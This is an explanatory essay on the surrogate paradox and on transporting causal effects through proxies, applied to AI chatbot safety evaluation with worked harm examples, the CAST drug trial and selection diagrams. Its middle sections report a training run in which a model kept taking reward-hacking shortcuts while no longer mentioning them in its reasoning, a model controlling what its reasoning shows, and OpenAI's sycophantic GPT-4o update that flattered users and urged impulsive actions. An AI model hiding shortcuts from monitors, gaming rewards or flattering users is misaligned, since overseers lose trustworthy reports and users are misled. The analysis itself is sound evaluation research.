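Chen and colleagues proposed the "consistent surrogate" to avoid the paradox. As Margueritte and colleagues restate it for a two-valued proxy, the proxy must be a mediator, and the treatment's average effect on the proxy multiplied by the proxy's average effect on the outcome must have the same sign as the treatment's effect on the outcome. A company needs a proxy that meets these conditions, but the definition does not help it check whether a given proxy does.

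It is possible to rule out the paradox using only quantities that a randomised trial could record. Let z be the severity of an answer, with higher values worse. The update can't increase total harm if all three of these conditions hold:

- **Fewer severe answers.** At every cut-off, the share of answers at least that severe is no higher for the updated model.
- **Severity predicts harm.** Under the current model, harm is at least as frequent after more severe answers as after less severe ones.
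- **No extra harm at the same severity.** Harm after answers of any given severity is no more frequent under the updated model.

The proof takes two steps:

Σ_z P(y | do(new), z) × P(z | do(new))
≤ Σ_z P(y | do(old), z) × P(z | do(new))
≤ Σ_z P(y | do(old), z) × P(z | do(old))

The top line is total harm under the updated model, and the bottom line is total harm under the current one. The first inequality holds because harm at each severity has not increased. The second holds because the updated model shifts answers towards severities that are less often followed by harm. The argument holds even if there are hidden common causes, because it compares frequencies rather than the effects of individual answers. It also requires less than the surrogacy condition, under which harm at each severity would have to be the same for both models.

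A company can test the condition about severe answers with test conversations alone, but it has to look at the whole distribution of scores. Suppose graders score answers 0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for unsafe, and harm follows 0.1%, 0.2% and 5% of them, respectively, under either model. The current model's 100,000 answers split into 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000, and the updated model's into 88,000, 5,000 and 7,000. The average score improves by 24%, from 0.25 to 0.19, because the updated model gives 10,000 fewer borderline answers. But it also gives 2,000 more unsafe answers, so harm rises by 24%, from 360 cases to 448. Ju and Geng propose criteria based on distributions because averages can mislead when a proxy has more than two values.

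Testing whether severity predicts harm requires following up users of the current model, which a company could do before it even builds the update.

The remaining condition, that harm has not increased at the same severity, is the hardest to check. Testing it directly requires outcomes from people who used the updated model, and the proxy was meant to avoid waiting for those. All three chatbot examples violate this condition. Harm after safe answers rises from 0.1% to 0.5% in the reliance example, harm after unflagged answers rises from 0.36% to 0.59% in the frankness example, and harm after unsafe answers rises from 5% to 16% in the example with two groups. If a two-valued proxy predicts harm and improves, but total harm rises, harm must have become more frequent after at least one of the two kinds of answer.

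Follow-up data could show such a rise, but not whether it is a direct effect of the update, because people with the same proxy value may not be comparable across the two models.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known medical example involves premature heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if the lower chambers of their heart often beat too early. Some drugs suppress these premature beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevent deaths.

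According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before randomising anyone, they tried to suppress each patient's premature beats with one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and checked the result with a portable heart monitor. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients. The drugs had suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared only patients whose proxy had responded to treatment.

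After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 assigned to matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. According to the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch, the totals in the final analysis were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. These deaths break down by cause as follows.

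| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The drugs made patients more likely to die from arrhythmia, which suppressing premature beats was supposed to prevent.

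A hidden common cause can explain why the drugs did not help, but not why deaths more than doubled. If a damaged heart causes both premature beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place and the death rate unchanged. For deaths to rise, either the drugs must have done other harm or suppressing the beats must itself have been dangerous. In their final analysis, the researchers said they did not know the mechanism.

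Watching for side effects would not have reliably revealed the problem either. The two groups did not differ in several non-fatal events that doctors might have taken as a warning, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. Researchers found the problem only by comparing deaths in the treated and placebo groups.

The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain from suppression. They stopped that trial too, after excess deaths early in treatment.

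CAST proves that a proxy can improve while harm gets worse, but it does not show how often this happens. It also provides little evidence about these drugs in other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the result well beyond the heart attack survivors in the trial, to conditions for which the trial provides no direct evidence.

### When training targets the proxy

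The CAST researchers chose each patient's drug by its effect on heart monitor readings. AI training does something similar on a much larger scale, making many small changes to a model and favouring those that raise a score. If the score is a safety proxy, or closely related to one, training favours any change that raises it, whether or not the change makes anyone safer. Goodhart's law describes this situation. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi quote it in *On the strength of goodhart's law* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

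Often safety still improves, but by less than the proxy suggests. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. The score is partly true safety and partly grading error, so the winner's score will usually have been raised by both. If safety and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, about half of the winner's lead over the average score reflects true safety.

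When a hidden factor affects both the proxy and the outcome, improving the proxy may not improve the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to score long answers highly. Training another model to raise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

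The target does not get worse in either case. It gets worse only if the changes that raise the score are themselves harmful or displace something useful. The 2022 paper also describes a case where the model actively manipulates its score. The experiments did not cover this case because the models were too weak, and the paper warns that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

### A penalty on written reasoning

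Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high training score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

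Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, as measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. But solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model's reasoning had become a misleading guide to how often it took shortcuts. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, with about 11 unmentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of about a tenth, from 89 to 80, and a count of hacking-related terms would suggest that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

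Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the training signal. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other one. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have appeared with further training anyway. Google studied one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

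Here the proxy is a consequence of the outcome. A model taking a shortcut tends to write about it, but deleting the words doesn't undo the shortcut, just as suppressing premature beats doesn't repair a heart. Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model might also be able to keep its reasoning clean without any such accident. Cheng (2026), quoting Google's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was very good at controlling what its reasoning showed. Nobody outside Google could have looked that up when the model came out, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

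### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said this behaviour could raise safety concerns around mental health and emotional over-reliance.

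The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company released the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

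The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training targeted something very close to what the A/B test measured. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. People click thumbs-up when an answer flatters them as well as when it helps them, so training could raise approval through flattery. An A/B test that relied on approval then counted the flattery as an improvement. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

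OpenAI also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. A proxy that works for each change separately could therefore still fail for the whole release.

The episode is incomplete evidence of the surrogate paradox. Ratings and test results looked good while the model's behaviour got worse by OpenAI's own standards, but OpenAI did not report how many users came to harm or whether that number rose. The company changed its policy and committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

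### Whether improvements keep matching

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argued that a proxy somebody is optimising should be judged by whether its improvements continue to match improvements in the target as optimisation pressure increases. Developers often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the target, but the talk argued that this is the wrong test for a proxy being optimised.

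The talk's model is the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. When the engine has less work to do, it speeds up. Spinning weights then swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. This feedback matches the supply of steam to the demand. Optimising a proxy also uses feedback, and the aim is for each improvement in the proxy to correspond to one in the target. Once that correspondence fails, further optimisation is no longer useful, however strongly the proxy and target are correlated.

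In the chatbot example, suppose the company reaches the updated model through three rounds of training. Each round reduces unsafe answers, while users' reliance on the model grows faster and faster. Harm follows 5% of unsafe answers throughout.

| | Unsafe answers | Harm after safe answers | Total harm per 100,000 | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 0.1% | 590 | |
| Round 1 | 7% | 0.1% | 443 | −147 |
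| Round 2 | 5% | 0.2% | 440 | −3 |
| Round 3 | 4% | 0.5% | 680 | +240 |

In every round, unsafe answers are at least ten times as likely to precede harm as safe ones, so the correlation always looks strong. But as the proxy improves, harm falls in the first round, barely changes in the second and rises in the third. The company should have stopped after round 2 at the latest, but someone who looked only at the proxy would have seen no reason to stop.

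A proxy with an excellent record can also fail suddenly if it stops matching its target. Early training may fix real faults because that is the easiest way to improve the score. Once those faults are gone, the remaining ways to improve the score may not help anybody. Measuring how well the proxy matches its target is difficult because it requires some information about the target. An engine governor works because the engine's speed responds to the load at once, but harm to users may take months to appear.

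### When optimisation is safe

A proxy can remain useful when it is optimised. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them. It models optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. The paper defines a "no Goodhart" case in which the proxy and the goal stay positively correlated above some threshold, and the average value of the goal approaches its maximum as m rises.

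Whether improving the proxy also improves the goal therefore depends on the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy never exceeds a fixed amount B, a proxy above m guarantees a goal above m − B, so raising the proxy without limit must also raise the goal. But most safety scores have a limit. A developer can't reduce unsafe answers below zero, and once these are rare, most of the remaining harm may come from something the score doesn't measure.

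Majka and colleagues describe causality as a central question in attempts to formalise Goodhart's law. Causal reasoning suggests that optimisation need not break a proxy if everything that changes the proxy also changes the outcome in the same direction. User approval does not meet this condition, because flattery raises it without helping anyone. Nor does a model's written reasoning, because the model can stop mentioning shortcuts and still take them. A count of unsafe answers would meet it if the only way to lower the count were to stop giving dangerous advice.

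Even when everything that raises a proxy also raises harm, the proxy can improve while harm gets worse, because training can reduce one kind of unsafe answer while increasing a more harmful kind. Suppose graders count both overdose instructions, which lead to harm 21% of the time, and clumsily worded answers, which do so 1% of the time, as "unsafe". An update that cuts clumsy answers from 8,000 to 1,000 but increases overdose instructions from 2,000 to 3,000 reduces the count of unsafe answers from 10,000 to 4,000, while cases of harm after those answers rise from 500 to 640. To avoid this, the proxy has to weight each kind of answer roughly by how often it leads to harm. If the graders counted each overdose instruction as 21 clumsy answers, the score would rise from 50,000 to 64,000, correctly showing that the update was worse.

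Harm also depends on causes that the proxy omits, such as how much people rely on the model. Training that targets unsafe answers doesn't directly target reliance, but it can change reliance by accident, and other parts of training may reward it. A developer can get some protection by keeping a few safety tests out of training, so that at least one test doesn't miss the same things as the training signal. This protection weakens if the developer keeps rejecting versions until one passes, because selecting versions this way also optimises for the test.

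## Carrying an effect to a new population through a proxy

In the chatbot test, the update cut harm from 590 to 296 cases per 100,000 risky conversations, because unsafe answers fell from 10% to 4%. Testers pick hard conversations, so suppose that in deployment the current model gives unsafe answers only 2% of the time, and the updated model 1.5%. The test's reduction of 294 cases per 100,000 can't carry over to deployment, because only 198 cases would occur there under the current model if harm follows each kind of answer as often as it did in the test.

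One of Kaur's minimum requirements for a safety evaluation is that test inputs have the same distribution as deployment inputs. This test fails that requirement, as would almost any test built from difficult cases. Pearl and Bareinboim require less, allowing two populations to differ as long as the analyst knows which mechanisms differ and can use measurements to correct for the differences.

Pearl and Bareinboim look for "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify applying a result to a new population if they were true. They complain that most writing on the subject instead lists "threats", meaning things that could go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. They suspect that researchers prefer this because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. OpenAI's warning that error rates on hard prompts do not represent average traffic is a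 threat in this sense. It is a good reason not to apply the error rate to ordinary users, but it doesn't show what anyone could conclude about them.

### Selection diagrams

To state such conditions, they draw a *selection diagram*. This is the causal diagram that the two populations share, plus a node S with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. A variable's mechanism is how its value depends on its causes, including unrecorded ones.

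S works like a switch. One setting, s, gives the test population, and another, s*, gives the target population. Probabilities in the target population carry a star, so P*(y | do(x)) means the same as P(y | do(x), s*). For the chatbot, S could point to any of three variables:

| Arrow | What differs in deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S → X | Which people use which model | Subscribers get the update first |
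| S → Z | How often a model gives unsafe answers | Real users ask easier questions |
| S → Y | How often harm follows the same kind of answer | Real users are more vulnerable |

By leaving out an arrow from S to a variable, the analyst assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. If S points to every variable, the analyst has no reason to believe that the populations have anything in common, and the test provides no information about deployment. An arrow from S to X does not by itself prevent the effect from carrying over, because the experiment sets X.

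### S-admissible variables

Whether a difference between populations matters depends on the paths from S to Y. A path is a chain of arrows, whichever way each arrow points. Knowing Z blocks the path S → Z → Y. If the analyst knows the answer a person got, knowing which population the answer came from adds no information about harm along this path.

In A → C ← B, C is a *collider* because two arrows meet there. The path between A and B is blocked until the analyst conditions on C or on one of its consequences. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin flips. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the other. But if someone reports that at least one is a tail, learning that the first is a head proves that the second is a tail.

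A set of variables is *S-admissible* if knowing those variables and the treatment blocks every path from S to Y, once all arrows into X have been erased. For such a set Z,

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

In words, people with the same z who receive the same treatment have the same risk in both populations.

Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in age, then age is S-admissible. The analyst can take the result for each age group a from Los Angeles and weight it by the size of that group in New York:

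P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_a P(y | do(x), a) × P*(a)

This is a *transport formula*, which computes an effect in the target population from quantities measured in both populations. Demographers have reweighted effects this way for over a century. Suppose the chatbot update prevents 400 cases of harm per 100,000 conversations with minors and 100 per 100,000 with adults. It then prevents 250 cases per 100,000 conversations in a test where half are with minors, but only 130 per 100,000 in deployment if a tenth are with minors.

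The formula can fail if the analyst replaces age with something that is only correlated with it. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skills as their example, and for a chatbot it might be spelling. Suppose the company recorded spelling mistakes instead of age, and deployed users make fewer mistakes than test users did. The age mix may be the same in both groups, with deployed users making fewer mistakes because their phones correct their spelling. In that case the test result applies without adjustment, and reweighting by spelling would introduce an error. If deployed users spell better because they are older, the result does need adjusting.

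Data on the recorded variables can't show which explanation is right. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gives two diagrams that are statistically indistinguishable, although only one allows the effect to carry over. The choice of formula therefore depends on causal knowledge from outside the data.

### The formula for a proxy

A proxy differs from age because the treatment changes it. Pearl objected to principal surrogacy because people use surrogates under conditions that have changed since the original study, and his example with Bareinboim includes such a change. A trial finds that a drug's effect on a biological marker predicts its effect on a disease. Manufacturers then look for other ways to control the marker, as they did with cholesterol, and sell them to the public. When researchers later return to the same city, the marker no longer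 responds to the drug as it did in the trial. The researchers want to know the drug's current effect on the disease without running another long trial.

A chatbot company can cause the same kind of change. Once it knows that unsafe answers matter, it may add filters and extra instructions to the deployed product, so that users see unsafe answers from each model less often than testers did.

In the diagram for this example, the treatment affects the outcome both directly and through the proxy, and S points only to the proxy:

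- X → Z → Y
- X → Y
- S → Z

The proxy Z is S-admissible here. Conditioning on Z blocks the path S → Z → Y but opens S → Z ← X → Y, where Z is a collider. Also conditioning on the treatment X blocks this second path.

The derivation begins with the effect in the target population:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

Next, split the outcome by the value of the proxy. This is ordinary probability and assumes nothing about the populations:

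= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) × P(z | do(x), s*)

Because Z is S-admissible, s* makes no difference to the link and can be dropped from it:

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x), s*)

Finally, write the remaining s* as a star:

**P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))**

Researchers estimate the effect by combining the link between proxy and outcome from the original study, which measured both, with how often each proxy value occurs in the new population. They don't have to measure the outcome in the new population.

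In this formula, the link between proxy and harm can differ between treatments, so a direct effect of treatment on harm does not bias the result. If the study found that safe answers from the updated model were more dangerous than safe answers from the current one, the formula would carry that difference over to deployment. The surrogacy condition is therefore unnecessary, provided that the study recorded outcomes under both models.

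### Measuring the proxy in deployment

The formula needs P*(z | do(x)), but usage logs provide only P*(z | x), the rate of unsafe answers among people who already use model x. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the logs are good enough if no hidden factor affects both which model people use and how safe its answers are.

Suppose the updated model gives unsafe answers in 1% of English conversations and 6% of conversations in other languages, which make up a tenth of all conversations. Its overall rate is then 1.5%. But if only subscribers have the update so far, and only 4% of their conversations are in other languages, the rate in the logs will be 1.2%. The company would then predict about 159 cases of harm per 100,000 conversations instead of 173.5.

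Other kinds of confounding don't matter for this term. If subscribers have better access to medical care but ask the same questions as everyone else, the logs still give the right rate of unsafe answers, though they would give a misleading comparison of harm.

Pearl and Bareinboim also mention a more expensive option, which is to run a second randomised experiment in the target population and measure only the proxy. This works even when treatment and proxy are confounded. For a chatbot, it would be an A/B test in which graders look at the answers and nobody follows up the users. Before release, a company would have to estimate the rate by simulating deployment.

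Sometimes it can also build the rate from parts. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment affects the proxy only through a further variable W, and the populations differ only in how the proxy depends on W. Then

P*(z | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | do(x)) × P*(z | w)

Let W be the answer as the model writes it and Z the answer that reaches the user after a filter. Suppose the filter is the only difference between test and deployment, and that it lets through 20% of unsafe answers and never makes a safe answer unsafe. The test rates of 10% and 4% then become 2% and 0.8%, and harm falls by 30%, from 198 cases to 139. The company can measure the filter's performance on the current model before anyone uses the new one, but the result applies to the new model only if the filter catches unsafe answers from both equally well.

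### A worked example

In the main example, the deployed rates are 2% and 1.5%. With the link from the test, in which harm follows 5% of unsafe answers and 0.1% of safe ones, the formula gives these totals for 100,000 risky conversations:

| | Unsafe answers | Harm after unsafe answers | Harm after safe answers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2,000 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| Updated model | 1,500 | 75 | 98.5 | 173.5 |

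The update reduces harm by 12% in deployment, compared with 50% in the test. It reduces unsafe answers by a quarter in deployment, compared with 60% in the test. Safe answers also account for about half of the harm under the current model in deployment, up from 15% in the test, and the update doesn't reduce the harm from safe answers.

Treating the proxy like age would hide the update's effect. Suppose half the deployed users have each model, so that 1.75% of all answers are unsafe. Reweighting by this overall rate, P*(z), predicts about 186 cases for each model. In this example, the update changes the number of cases only by changing how often answers are unsafe, and using the same weights for both models removes that difference.

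By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting this fall in harm directly would take about 382,000 deployed conversations per model, compared with about 8,500 for the fall in unsafe answers. Inferring the fall in harm from the fall in unsafe answers requires the link between the two to be the same in deployment as in the test.

### When deployed users are more vulnerable

Suppose deployed users are more vulnerable than the people in the test, so that harm follows 10% of unsafe answers instead of 5%. The selection diagram now has an arrow from S to Y. Conditioning on the proxy can't block a direct arrow, so the proxy is no longer S-admissible.

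| | Predicted harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 198 | 298 |
| Updated model | 173.5 | 248.5 |
| Cases prevented | 24.5 | 49.5 |

The company was right that the update helps, and it underestimated the benefit. But if it had set a limit of 250 cases per 100,000, it would have wrongly concluded that the current model met it.

The error in the effect is smaller than the errors in the totals. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), a paper on predicting the long-term effects of economic programmes, gives a general expression for this error. For a two-valued proxy that meets the surrogacy condition, it equals the error in the gap between the two harm rates (here 5 percentage points) multiplied by the update's effect on the rate of unsafe answers (half a percentage point), or 25 cases per 100,000. If the update had not changed the rate of unsafe answers, the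 error in the effect would have been zero, however wrong the totals were.

The company can repair the prediction if it knows what makes people vulnerable and can record it. Suppose harm follows 15% of unsafe answers to people who live alone and 2.5% of unsafe answers to others. If 20% of people in the test live alone, the average is 5%. If 60% of deployed users do, it is 10%. S then affects harm only through living alone, which with the proxy forms an S-admissible set. Writing v for the trait, the formula becomes

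P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Σ_v P(y | do(x), z, v) × P*(z, v | do(x))

If people who live alone get unsafe answers as often as everyone else, this gives the true totals of 298 and 248.5.

### When a hidden trait affects both the proxy and harm

An unrecorded trait that affects both the answers people get and their risk of harm can also make the formula fail, even if deployed users are no more vulnerable than people in the test and each person's risk after a given answer is the same in both settings.

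Take a single model, and suppose that half of users are vulnerable in both populations. Harm follows 10% of unsafe answers to vulnerable users and 2% of unsafe answers to others, and in this example it never follows a safe answer. In the test, 8% of both groups get an unsafe answer, perhaps because everybody works from the same scripts. In deployment people write their own messages, and vulnerable users tend to ask harder questions. Unsafe answers reach 3% of them and 1% of the others. For 100,000 users, divided equally between the two groups:

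| | Unsafe answers, vulnerable users | Unsafe answers, others | Harm | Harm per unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 + 80 = 480 | 6% |
| Deployment | 1,500 | 500 | 150 + 10 = 160 | 8% |

The company observes that 2% of users get an unsafe answer in deployment. It assumes that 6% of those users are harmed, as in the test, and predicts 120 cases of harm, but the actual number is 160.

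Let V be vulnerability. The diagram contains these arrows:

- X → Z → Y
- S → Z
- V → Z
- V → Y

S has no arrow to Y or to V, since neither people's vulnerability nor their response to a given answer has changed. But S and V both point into the proxy Z, which makes Z a collider on the path S → Z ← V → Y. Conditioning on Z opens this path, but if the company doesn't condition on Z, the path S → Z → Y is open. Either way S and Y are dependent, so without a record of V there is no S-admissible set.

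In the test, both groups get unsafe answers equally often, so getting one doesn't indicate which group a person belongs to. In deployment, three quarters of the people who get an unsafe answer are vulnerable. Because of the open path, the same proxy value therefore corresponds to a riskier group of people in deployment than in the test, although no individual's risk has changed.

The company knows that harm followed 6% of unsafe answers in the test and that 2% of deployed users get an unsafe answer. Both figures would be the same whether every unsafe answer in deployment went to a vulnerable user, causing 200 cases of harm, or none did, causing 40. A larger test would not help, because it would not show which deployed users get the unsafe answers.

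In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) use this kind of argument to prove that some effects can't be carried over. In their simplest case, people in the target population choose their own treatment, a hidden factor affects both that choice and the outcome, and S points to the outcome. They construct two models that give the same results for every experiment in the study population and the same observational data in both populations. Yet if everyone in the target population received the treatment, the outcome would occur with probability 1/2 in one model and with certainty in the other.

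They also provide an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or shows that none exists. In the second case, no formula can work for every system that fits the diagram, although stronger assumptions might still help. In their setting, the analyst can observe outcomes in the target population, which a company cannot do before release.

In the chatbot example, recording which users are vulnerable would solve the problem. The company would apply the 10% rate to the 1,500 unsafe answers that reach vulnerable users and the 2% rate to the other 500, and correctly predict 160 cases. It would need this information for both populations.

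### The link for a model nobody has used

So far we have assumed that the company has a study that recorded harm under both models. A drug company can have such a study because patients in a trial take the drug before it goes on sale. But if nobody outside the company has used an AI model, there is no record of what happens to people after they receive its answers, so the link P(y | do(new), z) has not been observed in any population.

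The company has to borrow the link from an earlier model:

| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study population | Link can be measured | No outcomes yet |
| Deployment after release | Not needed | Link the company needs |

Getting from the link it can measure to the link it needs takes two assumptions, because both the population and the model change. Start by splitting harm in deployment by the proxy:

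P*(y | do(new)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(new), z) × P*(z | do(new))

S-admissibility allows the company to replace the link in deployment with the link in the study population:

= Σ_z P(y | do(new), z) × P*(z | do(new))

That link still belongs to the new model, so it is still unknown. The surrogacy condition, under which harm at a given proxy value doesn't depend on the model, allows the company to replace it with the earlier model's link:

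= Σ_z P(y | do(old), z) × P*(z | do(new))

Neither assumption implies the other. A proxy might be S-admissible, so that each model's answers are as dangerous in deployment as in the study, while the new model's answers are more dangerous than the old model's in both. Or all models' answers might be equally dangerous within each population, but more dangerous in deployment than in the study.

A company that has followed users of its current model in deployment can estimate the link between the proxy and harm from those users. It must then assume that the surrogacy condition holds and that its users will not change in relevant ways after the release. The later users still count as a new population, since Pearl and Bareinboim's drug example also compares one place at two times.

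Another route is to combine an experiment that measured only the proxy with observational data on the outcome. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, derive

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | do(x))

for cases in which no hidden factor confounds treatment and outcome once the proxy is known. This removes the need for an experiment that records harm. But P(y | x, z) still has to come from people who received treatment x, so it can't supply the link for an unreleased model either.

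The surrogacy condition has to hold more exactly in deployment than in the test because unsafe answers are rarer in deployment. In the earlier example, harm followed 0.2% of the updated model's safe answers instead of 0.1%, and the update still reduced harm at the test rates of unsafe answers. At the deployed rates, it raises harm from 198 cases to 272. Reducing unsafe answers prevents only 25 cases, while the higher risk after safe answers makes nearly every conversation slightly more dangerous. One extra case of harm per 4,000 safe answers is enough to cancel the benefit in deployment, compared with about one per 330 in the test.

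Economists face the same problem when they want to know a programme's long-term effects before they can observe them. Athey and colleagues combine an experiment that recorded only short-term results with a separate data set that recorded short-term and long-term results but not who received the treatment. They require surrogacy in the experiment and a condition they call *comparability*, under which the link between short-term and long-term results is the same in both data sets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy as the assumption that this link does not change between treatment and control, and comparability as the assumption that it does not change between past experiments and the target experiment.

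Athey and colleagues prove that the data they assume are available can't contradict these assumptions, even when the data include a randomised experiment. A company with no outcome data from the new model is in the same position. Any data it has on how the proxy relates to harm for the old model, and on the new model's answers, are consistent with the new model's answers being as dangerous as the old model's or much more dangerous.

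The assumptions can still be close enough to the truth to be useful. Athey and colleagues tested them on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a randomised trial found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data from 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how short-term outcomes relate to long-term employment, without using data on who had been in the programme. They then applied this relationship to six quarters of Riverside data on employment, earnings and welfare, and predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points.

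With only one quarter of data, the predicted effect was 1.1 points, so the result depended on having a rich enough proxy. The conditions were also favourable, because the other three sites had run versions of the same programme, although they put more emphasis on training and Riverside on taking any available job. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor more than these sites did from each other, and nobody can check a prediction about it against long-term results that don't exist yet.

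Athey and colleagues give an example of how a new treatment can break a reliable link between a proxy and an outcome. People who click on informative advertisements are more likely to buy, so clicks are a reasonable proxy for sales. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so predicting sales from clicks as before would overestimate them. Also recording how long people stay on the website would probably reduce the error. A chatbot company could likewise record how heavily people use the product as well as how safe its answers are. In the earlier examples, this might have revealed the growing reliance.

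A hidden trait can violate both surrogacy and comparability. In the vulnerability example, the model and S both have arrows into the proxy, so conditioning on the proxy opens the paths X → Z ← V → Y and S → Z ← V → Y. The link between proxy and harm can then change with either the model or the population. Athey and colleagues note that such a trait violates surrogacy even without a direct effect, and will typically violate comparability too. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) treats unobserved confounding as a limitation of their method and develops an alternative for cases where it occurs.

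In tests of language models, a link between proxy and outcome borrowed from one system has already failed on another, though the outcome was more convenient to measure than harm. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a cheap model's scores to predict the verdicts of a more expensive one, GPT-5, on 4,961 prompts. They learned the link between score and verdict on one system and applied it to four others. It held for a near-copy of the original, a premium model and a system with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, where GPT-5's verdicts averaged 0.31 lower than the link predicted. That is a large error on a scale where the paper uses 0.72 as an example of a system's overall value.

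All the systems answered the same prompts, so a change in the prompts can't explain the failure. The unhelpful system wrote a different kind of answer, and the proxy scores no longer meant the same thing. Testing on perfectly realistic conversations removes differences between populations, but it would not have prevented this failure, which came from a difference between models.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend measuring the expensive outcome on a small sample for every new system and checking whether the proxy's predictions are right on average. This check is weaker than the surrogacy condition, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A company can run it before release if the outcome is an expert's opinion of an answer, but if the outcome is harm, the sample has to come from people who have already used the new model.

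## How much of the mechanism has to be known

The transport formula applies a link between proxy and harm from one population to another. Before anyone in the new population is harmed, a company needs some reason to believe that the link is the same in both. Philosophers of science call the general version of this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks raised the problem in 1996, and Daniel Steel developed it in a 2008 book. As Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

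1. Populations nearly always differ in ways that affect how a treatment works, so nobody can simply assume that an effect found in one will hold in another.
2. To carry an effect over, researchers must therefore show that the target population is similar in the relevant respects.
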